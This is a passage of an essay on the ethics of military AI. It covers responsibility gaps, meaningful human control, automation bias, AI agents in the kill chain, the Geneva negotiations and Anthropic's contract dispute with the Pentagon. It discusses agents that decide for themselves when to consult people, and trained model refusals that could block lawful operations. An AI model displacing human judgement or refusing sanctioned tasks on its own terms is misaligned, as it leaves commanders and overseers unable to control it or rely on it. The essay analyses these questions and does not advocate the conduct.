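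The two problems differ somewhat, because in Sparrow's version of the surrender case an inquiry would find that a machine had made the decisive choice. At Nagasaki, people made the decisive choices. Those who contributed to the bombing all had reasons for what they did, and many left diaries, minutes or memoirs. Investigators could have questioned Groves about the order he drafted. An inquiry might have been difficult, and it might have found several officials to blame for different things.

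Long before AI-enabled weapons existed, people worried that organisations weaken their members' sense of responsibility. Renic and Schwarz, in *Crimes of Dispassion*, quote the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned that when an organisation uses people as "cogs and levers and rods", it matters little that they are flesh and blood. An official who does one small task and never asks what it is for can help to kill many people without feeling responsible for any of them. General Thomas Handy signed the order to bomb Hiroshima, but it would be odd to say that he decided to bomb it.

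AI seems mainly to widen this old gap. It adds engineers, data suppliers and testers to the list of contributors, many of whom will never learn which attacks they helped make possible. It gives the people in charge a new excuse, that the system recommended the attack, and may give them less time to ask questions. AI also creates a new gap, when a carefully tested machine does something nobody could have foreseen, but this gap is probably small. Nobody was punished for the Kabul strike, and that outcome did not depend on either the wider gap or the new one.

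Better records could make responsibility easier to assign. The minutes of 1945 leave gaps, whereas a modern targeting system could preserve every input and approval. But a record helps only if somebody with authority wants to use it. The Americans who tried Yamashita for what he should have known did not ask what Truman should have known about Hiroshima.

### Asking what the weapons will lead to

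Elke Schwarz, a professor at Queen Mary University of London, argues in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (*Ethics & International Affairs*, September 2026) that the debate has concentrated on the wrong problem. She says that despite "reams of scholarship" on the responsibility gap, attention keeps going to technical and legal matters, such as how to design a responsible system or show that it complies with the law of war. She considers these matters important, but says an attack can be lawful and still be wrong. She would rather ask whether current choices are "likely to propel us into a more violent future".

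She takes "responsibility", which comes from a Latin word for pledging something in return, to mean a relation between people in which those who use force treat everyone it affects as human and not as data points. In her view, an army could name an accountable commander for every drone, keep perfect logs and compensate every family, and still have stopped thinking about the people it kills. In *On the new demise of ethics* (2025), she argued that ethics was already disappearing from war as armed forces became able to inflict large-scale violence at machine speed.

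The surrender case supports her up to a point. Suppose the army fixes the drone so that it never attacks a surrendering soldier again. Because patrols no longer endanger its own pilots, the government might be more willing to order them, and perhaps to start the next war. The drone would kill nobody wrongfully, so nobody would be to blame for such a killing, but more people might die. Requiring somebody to answer for each death would not reveal this problem.

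Competition between armies makes the problem worse. Sparrow predicted in 2007 that once one country had weapons that could fight without human oversight, every other country would have a powerful incentive to acquire them, because people would be too slow to compete. Each government might be responding reasonably to its rivals, yet the result could be bad for all of them. The Carnegie Council, introducing an interview with Schwarz, describes a military technology industry that relies on perpetual conflict to test and improve its weapons. That gives the industry a worrying incentive, but it doesn't show that the industry has caused any war.

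Schwarz's question about the future is also much harder to answer than the question of who is to blame. Investigators can establish what a commander knew before a patrol, but nobody can observe the wars that would have happened without autonomous weapons. Asking about the future also does not imply that Ukraine should stop building them, since a country under invasion may reasonably think that it faces a violent future either way and that better drones would help it survive.

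It can still change what people discuss before they deploy a weapon, as the Chicago scientists tried to do in June 1945 when they warned of an arms race. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years later. It might well have done so even without the bombing of Hiroshima, since its spies had told Stalin about the project long before.

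## Does a person who approves each strike control the weapon?

Armies that use AI to find targets usually say that a person still approves each attack. That approval should mean somebody has judged the target and can answer for the result. The lieutenant who had to watch twelve drones at once also had the power to stop an attack, but had almost no chance to use it.

In 2013, the British campaign group Article 36 began asking governments to require "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes wrote for the group in 2016 that a person who presses a fire button when a computer prompts her, without understanding the situation, does not have such control.

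### Tracking and tracing

The most influential account of what "meaningful human control" requires comes from the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, who proposed two conditions in 2018. The first, tracking, requires that a weapon, together with the people and procedures around it, respond to the relevant moral reasons of those who design and use it, and to the relevant facts where it operates. The second, tracing, requires that at least one person in the chain of design and use understand both what the system can do and that others may fairly blame her for its effects.

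Suppose software gives a man on a rooftop a score of 91 out of 100 as a probable fighter, and an officer has fifteen seconds to approve a strike. The man is mending a water tank. To test for tracking, we can ask whether the strike would go ahead either way if he were holding a rifle or a wrench. If the video is too grainy to show the difference, the strike would go ahead in both cases, so the officer's approval does not make it depend on what he is holding, the fact that matters most. With a better camera and two minutes to look, she could make the strike depend on that fact.

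She may also not know what produced the score, and then the killing does not trace to her in the required sense. It might trace to the commander who chose the fifteen-second limit, if he knew how often the software confused workmen with fighters. He would then be to blame for a weapon that nobody on duty could make respond to the right reasons, so an attack can pass the tracing test but fail the tracking test.

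Neither condition includes a final approval, and neither guarantees that an attack is right. The bombing of Hiroshima closely followed the Target Committee's reasons, since its members wanted to destroy much of a city and the bomb did so. It did not follow Truman's reasons, if he meant what he wrote in his diary about sparing women and children. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could say that the committee's reasons were not the relevant moral ones. But if only good reasons count, no atrocity is ever under human control. That would be a strange conclusion, because war crimes courts hold people responsible for atrocities.

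### How people respond to a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. The psychologist Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested for it in 2024 by asking people to make simulated decisions about whether to kill. Participants watched a quick series of aerial photographs, each with a symbol marking the people in it as enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say whether it had shown enemies or civilians. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the participant could change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

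In the first experiment, 135 people in a laboratory reversed about 58 per cent of their identifications when the robot disagreed. In the second, 423 people online reversed about 67 per cent. According to a summary from the researchers' university, participants' first answers were right about 70 per cent of the time and their final answers about half the time.

The participants' deference is understandable, because it usually makes sense to defer to a more accurate adviser. If your memory is right seven times in ten and a robot is right nine times in ten, the robot will be right in about four out of five of your disagreements. Nobody had told the participants that the advice was worthless. They were wrong to trust an adviser whose record they did not know, and an officer whose army has never measured its software's error rate is in the same position.

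Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran a much larger study, also published in 2024, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some received advice from a human analyst or an AI system, and the researchers varied how competent they said the adviser was. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and the adviser's stated competence also affected whether people changed their answers.

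If that pattern holds for soldiers, a one-day course on a new targeting program could leave officers more likely to overtrust it than no course at all. But Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already differed in knowledge, and did not train anyone. Both studies also used members of the public. An experienced officer might be better at resisting bad advice, or might have stopped checking the software's advice after seeing it succeed so often.

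A trained crew made the same mistake with the Patriot, an American air defence system. On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission and killed both men on board, Kevin Main and David Williams. The computer had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The Tornado's identification signal was probably not working, and the British inquiry found that the rules for recognising such missiles were too broad. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and believed they were defending themselves.

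On 2 April another Patriot unit killed Nathan White, an American naval pilot. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that false tracks had made it look as though a ballistic missile was approaching. An officer ordered the launchers to be made ready. One was in automatic mode, so it fired without a further order.

A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, reported in 2005 that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained crews to trust the software. It also pointed out that with 41,000 coalition flights and 60 Patriot units, the system had millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy. Two fatal mistakes is a low rate, but a crew has little reason to expect any particular alarm to be false when the computer is right nearly every time.

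### The case against a human in the loop

Davidovic, a philosopher at the University of Iowa, argues in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* (2022) that requiring a human often fails to deliver the safety and responsibility people want from it. Davidovic thinks testing should determine whether a person makes a weapon safer. If a ship's defences killed two bystanders a year when operating on their own and five when a sailor approved each shot, the approval requirement would be hard to justify to the families of the three additional people killed.

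Human crews sometimes introduce the error. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's system correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but frightened members of the crew misread the altitude data and reported that it was descending towards them.

This argument is strong for incoming missiles, when a few seconds' delay may sink the ship. It is much weaker for an air campaign against people in their homes, because a man asleep in his flat will probably still be there in ten minutes. When an officer spends 20 seconds on such a target, as one of Abraham's sources described doing in Gaza, the hurry comes mostly from the number of strikes her commanders want.

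Davidovic's more original argument is about how developers test these systems. They test the software and its operators together, and when the results are poor, they often change what the operators see. She imagines software that identifies legitimate targets better than people can. In tests, the operators keep rejecting correct recommendations when the target is next to something that looks like a school bus but isn't. The developers remove the misleading detail from the screen. The operators then accept the recommendations and accuracy improves, but the change also makes it easier for the operators to do less.

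Suppose the software recommends 100 strikes, all correct except one on a school bus. Wary operators reject that one and five good ones, so they decide correctly 95 times. After the redesign, they approve all 100 and are right 99 times. A developer who counted correct decisions would prefer the redesign, even though the operators would then approve the strike on the bus. No decent officer would count a missed target and a dead child as equal errors, as this score does.

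So the redesign might improve the results while weakening tracking, at least in the rare cases where a human check matters most. Davidovic concludes that pretend control is dangerous because it distracts people from other solutions, including not using AI for some tasks. Human checks can still be useful, however.

 

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, give an example of a check that works. Security software flags an unarmed person as a threat, for reasons nobody can reconstruct. An operator looks at the video, sees no weapon, and takes no action. She catches the error because the video gives her evidence of her own. They agree that a person in the loop may lack the understanding, speed or presence of mind to intervene, and suggest treating judgement as a finite resource. On that view, an officer who reviews 200 recommendations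 in a shift has less judgement left for the last than for the first.

### Control before launch

Commanders can also control a weapon by limiting where and when it operates and which types of target it attacks, as Wood recommends. Davidovic gives the example of Aegis, the combat system on the *Vincennes* and many other American warships, which can engage more than 100 targets at once. The commander selects "doctrines" for different threats, and might let the ship fire by itself at fast, low missiles in the open ocean but require approval for anything that flies like an aircraft near a civilian air route.

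Another of Davidovic's examples is CODE, an American project to let one person supervise a group of drones. The operator draws a box on a map, the drones search inside it, and the operator then confirms each target and accepts the plan of attack. Davidovic doubts that these last two steps add anything morally if the system works as well without them. Suppose an operator attacks a man because he is in enemy territory, wears an enemy uniform, carries a rocket launcher and is approaching a friendly base. Davidovic sees no significant moral difference between this and instructing a base's defences to attack anyone who fits the same description, provided the data are equally good.

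The two methods are equivalent only if whoever wrote the description thought of everything that could matter, including surrender. That is realistic for a weapon that targets radars at sea, so limits set in advance can secure tracking quite well there. Tracing is also easier, because the commander who set the limits can understand what they allow. Neither is true of a weapon that targets people in a town.

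### When an agent prepares the decision

An operator who checks a recommendation needs information that the software has not already filtered. The use of AI agents in the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it, could take that information away. These agents use a large language model to plan their own steps towards a goal, with access to databases, sensors and other tools. Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that such agents are incompatible with human control when armies use them to combine intelligence or manage a battle.

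She imagines a commander who tells an agent in plain language that one of several trucks may hold a hostage and asks it to work out which. The agent might find that three cameras picked up a patch of blue matching the hostage's clothes. It could send another drone for a closer look, or settle for less certainty because it has a record of shade altering a vehicle's colour on a previous mission. It would also decide when to consult a person, whereas the designers of older systems fixed the points for human input in advance.

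Her argument from there runs roughly as follows:

1. Human control requires that human judgement be a key part of the explanation and justification of an attack.
2. The way intelligence is combined often determines why an army hits one target and not another.
3. An agent that combines the intelligence takes over the judgements that matter at that stage.
4. So when an agent does this work, human judgement is no longer a key part of the explanation.

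A critic could object that commanders have never combined the intelligence themselves. Truman relied on a telegram that left out one of the bombs, and he had no way of knowing. Davidovic's argument still holds, because an analyst's judgement is human judgement, and an inquiry can ask the analyst why she discarded a report. But the objection does suggest that a commander may have no less control with an AI agent than with a careless staff. Responsibility is harder to trace with an agent, because a person no longer makes the decisive choice.

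The third premise also seems too strong for some uses. If an agent points to one truck and a person watches that truck for an hour, her judgement may still explain the attack. If she has thirty seconds and sees only the three images the agent selected, her judgement probably doesn't explain it. Davidovic considers the objection that people could supervise the agents in real time, but finds it hard to imagine a form of supervision that would not need an agent.

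Davidovic acknowledges that it is unclear how far armies have got with this. An American defence strategy of January 2026 promised to develop agents for everything from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution", and the Pentagon then offered $100 million in prizes for software that lets people direct groups of unmanned vehicles in ordinary language. She also cites the use of language models in the 2026 war on Iran as a sign of how widely the American military uses them, though this does not show that a model selected or misidentified any particular target. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) observes that public information does not always establish how far people were involved in individual attacks.

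Davidovic rejects a ban on these uses as unrealistic. That seems a fair prediction, given how much speed matters to armies, but without a ban, more depends on the rules on human control.

### What the Pentagon requires

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack, and American officials have said that the appropriate level can differ between weapons.

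Several of its provisions relate to tracking. A weapon must work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. It must also complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or ask for further instructions. Other provisions relate to tracing, and require that operators be adequately trained and that the controls be easy to understand and show clearly what the system is doing.

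The directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces receive them. But it exempts some human-supervised weapons that defend bases and ships, probably including systems much like the Patriot. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. The directive is Pentagon policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it.

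### The text agreed in Geneva

Governments have discussed a common rule since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts adopted "elements" for a possible instrument but did not decide whether it should be legally binding.

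The elements begin with a description of lethal autonomous weapons. In a United Nations transcript of the last day's talks, the Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained that the description depends on what a system can do, not on its intended purpose. It covers a weapon if the people planning the attack chose only a class of targets and left the system to pick among them, but not if they chose a specific group of targets, such as a particular enemy formation. On that reading, the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia would probably count, because its operators seem to have told it to look for a kind of object rather than a particular tank.

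The elements also require human judgement and control. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC welcomed the July draft's detailed measures for this. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), the draft measures included a means of switching a system off and assurances that only a human could change its targets and mission. The July draft also prohibited weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires.

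The group softened some of this in its final week. In den Bosch told delegates on 3 September that it was difficult to ensure that people understood a weapon, so his new text required only that it "can be understood", according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He used similar words when he presented the adopted elements a week later. The change is small, but tracing requires somebody who actually understands the weapon. A manual that no officer has read would meet the new wording without giving anyone control of the weapon.

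The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records other losses that delegates described at a meeting later that month. France said limits on a system changing its own mission were among the matters still missing. Panama regretted that some guidance on how to apply human judgement in practice was absent. Austria called the common ground "no minor feat", although it complained that a few delegations had demanded deletions and fundamental changes at the last minute.

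### A two-year mandate

In October the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations. According to the ICRC, 163 states support that call. Resolutions of this kind are not binding, but the number shows that opponents of a treaty are a small minority.

They include some of the states most likely to build the weapons. At the September meeting, Russia argued that existing law applies in full to weapons that use AI, and that it had heard no convincing case for further restrictions. It said such weapons could reduce the harm of war. It called human control important for obeying the law, but wanted each state to decide what form that control should take.

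In its September statement, the American delegation praised the text on human judgement and asked for several more years of expert work on how existing law applies, along with voluntary exchanges about national practice. It did not reject a treaty. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reports that by November Washington had proposed non-binding guidelines, which would take five years to draft.

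The treaty's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia held up the first day by insisting that observers speak only at the end. Before the meeting, Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed starting negotiations on a set of rules. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", and according to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference settled on "develop". The conference ended early on 21 November and gave the expert group a two-year mandate to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol.

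A News reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted that the conference had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". It urged states to act on the First Committee's call, to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest.

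The slower course has some merit, because the agreement would do little good if the countries with the most advanced weapons stayed out, as the United States, Russia and China have stayed out of the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. But that treaty led most countries to give up the mines, and governments negotiated it outside the Geneva convention because consensus there had produced too little. Two more years is also a long time to wait when Ukraine says Russia has been testing autonomous drones over a Ukrainian city since May.

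### Would these rules secure control?

If the final instrument kept the July draft's ban on weapons with unpredictable effects, it would support tracking at the level of the whole weapon. The ICRC wants to go further and confine autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Its example is a civilian bus that carries troops in the morning and returns to civilian use before the strike. A weapon confined to warships would not need to detect such a change. Earlier drafts included this restriction, but the July draft did not. Restoring it would probably protect civilians more than adding another sentence about judgement, because it would keep the weapons out of situations where judgement is hardest.

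The effect of the existing wording depends on who interprets it. Türkiye joined the September consensus on the understanding that "control and human judgment" creates no legal standard beyond existing law and does not require constant direct control. The second point is reasonable, since a commander can control a radar-hunting weapon through the limits she sets. But if each state may also choose its own form of control, as Russia wants, a state could decide that it has control when an officer has fifteen seconds and a grainy video to decide on a strike.

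The larger gap concerns the person who approves each strike. The Geneva text covers weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention. It may cover a Patriot even when the crew approves each launch, because the system can fire by itself. Software that only compiles a target list cannot fire anything, so a program like Lavender appears to fall outside it. The Pentagon's directive is also about weapon systems. An officer who approves hundreds of recommended strikes therefore works mainly under the ordinary law of war, which requires her to do everything feasible to verify a target but does not specify how long that should take.

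An army could test fairly cheaply whether an officer's approvals amount to control. Airport security agencies add fake images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage to check whether screeners are paying attention. A targeting staff could similarly insert false recommendations, blocked from reaching a weapon, and count how many the officers rejected. If officers approved nine out of ten of the false recommendations, they would not be controlling the strikes. Both the directive and the July draft call for realistic testing, but a trial held before a system enters service will not show how carefully a tired officer reads her screen in the third week of a bombing campaign.

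## Are the builders responsible, and may they set conditions on use?

An officer who approves a strike relies on software that other people designed and sold, and those people may share the blame for what it does. Oppenheimer raised this issue about himself when he first met Truman, on 25 October 1945, and told him something about having blood on his hands. Truman thought the blood was on his own hands, because he had used the bomb.

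In the popular version of the story, Truman offers Oppenheimer a handkerchief and then tells an aide never to bring him back. The historian Bill Black traces these details to their sources in *Blood on Our Hands* (Contingent Magazine, 2023). The earliest account is a May 1946 memo in which Truman complained to Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, about a "cry baby" scientist who had wrung his hands and said "they had blood on them". That December, David Lilienthal, chairman of the new Atomic Energy Commission, wrote in his journal that Truman said he had told the scientist "the blood was on my hands" and to let the president worry about it.

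Truman's sharpest line, "He didn't set that bomb off. I did", comes from a 1969 interview with Acheson. Acheson claimed to have been in the room, but Truman's calendar lists only Oppenheimer and Robert Patterson, the new secretary of war. A biographer who had interviewed Oppenheimer quotes him as saying "we have blood on our hands", and that "we" might have included Truman. Black doubts there was a handkerchief at all. The exact words are uncertain, but Truman's view of who was responsible is fairly clear, since he repeated the story himself.

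Truman's remark suggests that responsibility passes completely from the builder to the lawful user. The opposite view is that a builder is complicit in any wrongful use she could have foreseen. Truman's view has some appeal, because voters can remove a president but not a physicist. But it fits Oppenheimer badly. The Target Committee met in his office, and he signed the Science Panel's advice that no demonstration was likely to end the war. If Truman really believed that Hiroshima was a military base, Oppenheimer knew more than the president did about who would die, and a builder can hardly hand all the responsibility to a user who understands less.

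### Should anyone design weapons?

Galliott and Forge (2021), in *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, agree that designers bear some responsibility but disagree about what follows. Forge, an Australian philosopher of science, says that weapons are the only artefacts whose main purpose is to kill. He holds a weapon's designer responsible for providing a means to kill, and also for deaths in a particular conflict if she had reason to believe the weapon would be used there. He does not hold a truck's designer responsible when a terrorist drives it into a crowd. He also does not hold Paul Mauser responsible for the massacres that German squads carried out in the Soviet Union with a rifle designed in 1898.

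Forge thinks it would be wrong to blame Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi for Hiroshima just because they helped develop the bomb. That seems right about Szilard, who started work because he feared a German bomb and later tried to prevent a surprise attack on Japan. But Fermi is responsible by Forge's own test, because he sat on the Science Panel in June 1945 and had every reason to expect an attack on a Japanese city.

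Forge also makes the much stronger claim that nobody should design weapons at all. He argues that causing harm, or providing the means to cause it, is justified only if it prevents at least as much harm. A design can outlast the war it was made for. The Soviets were right to build T-34 tanks to fight the Germans, but their army later used tanks of the same type to crush uprisings in East Germany and Hungary. No designer can foresee every use, so Forge concludes that none can have good reason to think her weapon will be used only justly.

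This is stricter than Forge's principle requires. A design could prevent more harm than it causes even if some of its uses are unjust, and the T-34, which helped defeat Nazi Germany, may be an example. He approves of the factories that built the tanks, but they could not have done so without a design.

Galliott, who has worked on ethics for armed forces, thinks engineers may have a duty to help build AI-enabled weapons, because if careful companies withdraw, less reputable ones will build them without safeguards, such as software that recognises a red cross and aborts the strike. This is a good reason for some engineers to stay if they can get the safeguards included. Galliott goes too far when he says that the state needs people to be its tools, and that refusing a task everyone else has approved may be wrong. Most Americans approved of the atomic bombings, but a physicist who had refused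 to help with them would not have wronged anybody. Galliott also says that responsible manufacturers should let their engineers build in limits or decline projects, so it is unclear what they should do when the state wants the weapon without the limits.

Forge's test is harder to apply to AI that nobody designed to kill. Project Ploughshares' *AI's Oppenheimer moment?* points out that Ukraine has adapted computer vision developed for commercial purposes, so engineers can contribute to a war without intending to. If only purpose counts, a language model is more like the truck than the rifle. But a company that signs a contract with a defence ministry knows who its customer is and roughly what the customer does, unlike a truck company whose truck a terrorist uses. The builder's responsibility then depends mostly on what she could foresee.

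### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, which makes Claude, tried to limit such uses by contract. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, told the company to remove its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, which banned lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

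On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. He met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. Otherwise, he said, the department would either label the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

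Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments like the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, his under secretary, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about the draft contract to say, "I think we are very close here."

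Other developers were more willing. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon that reportedly included a "safety layer". Amodei dismissed the layer as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. Hegseth's January order would in any case require new suppliers to accept the lawful-use clause.

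The department had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, and that the law at issue covered adversaries who might sabotage a system. She added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but said the case depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The law firm Steptoe's summary, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), explains that under this law the department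 did not have to show malice, only a reasonable fear that Claude might fail to cooperate during an operation.

The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, though this ruling does not bar other agencies from using it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

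Michael has not softened his position. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that he told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic also forbids using Claude for battlefield management and weapons development. Those prohibitions go beyond the two restrictions in Lin's undisputed facts.

### A bomb that will not go off over a city

a16z's *AI's Oppenheimer Moment* defends the government's position with a thought experiment. a16z is a venture capital firm that invests in technology companies, so it has a financial interest in how governments buy from them.

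One thought experiment puts the reader in Truman's position in mid-1945. Oppenheimer runs the McBombalds Corporation, a private company that makes fast food and weapons and owns the atomic bomb. He has two bombs for sale but will not allow the president to use them on Japanese cities. He offers either a demonstration in an uninhabited place or a bomb with a kill switch that disarms it whenever it detects a population centre. McBombalds keeps its own bombs and can disable the kill switch on those.

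a16z's argument from there runs roughly as follows:

1. If Anthropic is right about AI, companies are building something as consequential as the atomic bomb.
2. Somebody will decide how armed forces use it.
3. A company that sets conditions takes some of that decision away from the government.
4. Critics of the government have not shown that anyone else deserves this power.
5. So, until they do, the government should have it.

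a16z grants that the McBombalds case has no obvious answer and that the government will not always be the best steward of a new technology. But it says criticism is "pointless" if it ignores the question of whom to trust.

### Is a limit in a contract a veto?

The third premise resembles Hegseth's accusation that Anthropic wanted "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". A veto blocks an action no matter who tries to carry it out. McBombalds has a veto over atomic bombing because nobody else sells the bomb. A printer who refuses to print a party's leaflets has no veto over its campaign if the party can use another printer. Hegseth said he had other vendors, which would mean Anthropic had no veto either.

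Unlike a contract term, the kill switch also works at the moment of use. Lin's order describes Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon as purely contractual. The company could not see the department's prompts, and it could not alter Claude or shut it down once someone else had deployed it. Anthropic could not have stopped an officer from breaking the agreement, though it might have complained afterwards.

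Two pieces of evidence favour the Pentagon. Michael testified that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit. If that is accurate, an officer might have needed a company's permission in the middle of an attack, which is quite close to a veto. The appeals court noted that Anthropic trains some restrictions into Claude itself. A trained refusal works more like the kill switch, especially if the army discovers the refusal only when it needs the model. Suppliers should therefore disclose such refusals before the sale and let the buyer test for them.

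The most alarming part of a16z's story is that McBombalds keeps working bombs for itself, and selling Truman two bombs without conditions would not reduce that arsenal. If private companies are too powerful to be trusted with advanced AI, governments need laws about what the companies themselves may do with it. An "all lawful uses" clause in a sales contract cannot replace those laws.

### May a seller refuse?

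Hardly anyone in the dispute denies that a company may decline to sell. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, takes the Pentagon's side but accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. Thayer objects to a supplier that stays while reserving control over lawful military uses.

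That complaint has some merit once soldiers depend on the product. According to Freedom Bunker, the Pentagon used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed, and a sudden refusal during an operation could have led to deaths. This is a good reason to demand clear terms and a long notice period, or to buy from another company, but it does not justify Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all dealings with Anthropic, including ones unrelated to defence. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports a similar worry from 17 former officials, who told the appeals court that no company can keep its safety commitments if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" may lead to a designation.

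A refusal is harder to defend when only one company can supply something a country urgently needs. In McBombalds' world, Truman could ask Congress for power to seize the bombs. Seizure would also shift the blame, because responsibility passes to the user most completely when the builder had no choice. Engineers whose bombs the state had taken against their will would have a much better claim than Oppenheimer to be blameless.

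### Unreliability and conscience

Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. Anthropic also said that giving up the limits on Claude's use would contradict its "deeply held values".

These grounds differ in how long they last and who can best judge them. A crane maker who forbids loads above ten tonnes knows something about the crane that the buyer may not, and will raise the limit when she builds a stronger one. If a company believes that no machine should choose whom to kill, better test results won't change its mind, and its opinion deserves no more weight than any other thoughtful citizen's. The department therefore had more reason to defer to Anthropic about reliability than about values. The surveillance limit rests mainly on values, since Amodei's chief worry was that existing law had not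 anticipated what AI can do.

The Pentagon could reply that a warning about reliability would have been enough, because it tests models before it uses them. But the people most at risk from an unreliable weapon are bystanders, who have not accepted the risk. A supplier who knows that its product often mistakes workmen for gunmen, and still sells it for targeting gunmen, shares the blame for the workmen killed, even if the manual mentions the problem.

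The department also argued that Claude was unreliable, but it feared that Claude would refuse a lawful task. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, as saying at the hearing in May that "the model is still unpredictable". Refusing an order and killing the wrong person are different failures, but a model too unpredictable for the supply chain is surely too unpredictable to choose targets by itself. By the time of Lin's ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so Claude's unpredictability was a reason for caution about every supplier.

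Anthropic stood apart because it had openly refused two uses. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a supplier's "honest and upfront" limits are not what Congress meant by a supply chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

### What counted as lawful in 1945

An "all lawful uses" clause protects only as much as the law does, and in practice the buyer's lawyers interpret the law first. In 1945 no treaty contained a rule of proportionality, and no court ruled against the bombings until 1963. If McBombalds had sold its bombs for all lawful uses, it would have had few grounds under the clause to object in July 1945.

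The kill switch would have done better, because it would have roughly enforced the rule of distinction and carried out the instruction that Truman recorded in his diary. If the bombings were wrong, the company in a16z's story was right and the president was wrong. If Stimson was right that the bombings were the lesser evil, the switch would have led to more deaths. But the objection would then be that the switch was a mistake, regardless of who installed it.

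One company setting a good condition does not show that companies in general should set them. Another McBombalds might refuse to let the president attack a country where it sells a lot of hamburgers, and voters could not remove its board. Conditions are easier to defend when the seller announces them in advance, applies them equally to every operation and leaves the buyer free to go elsewhere. Anthropic's two limits largely met those standards, though an exception granted by telephone would not have met them.

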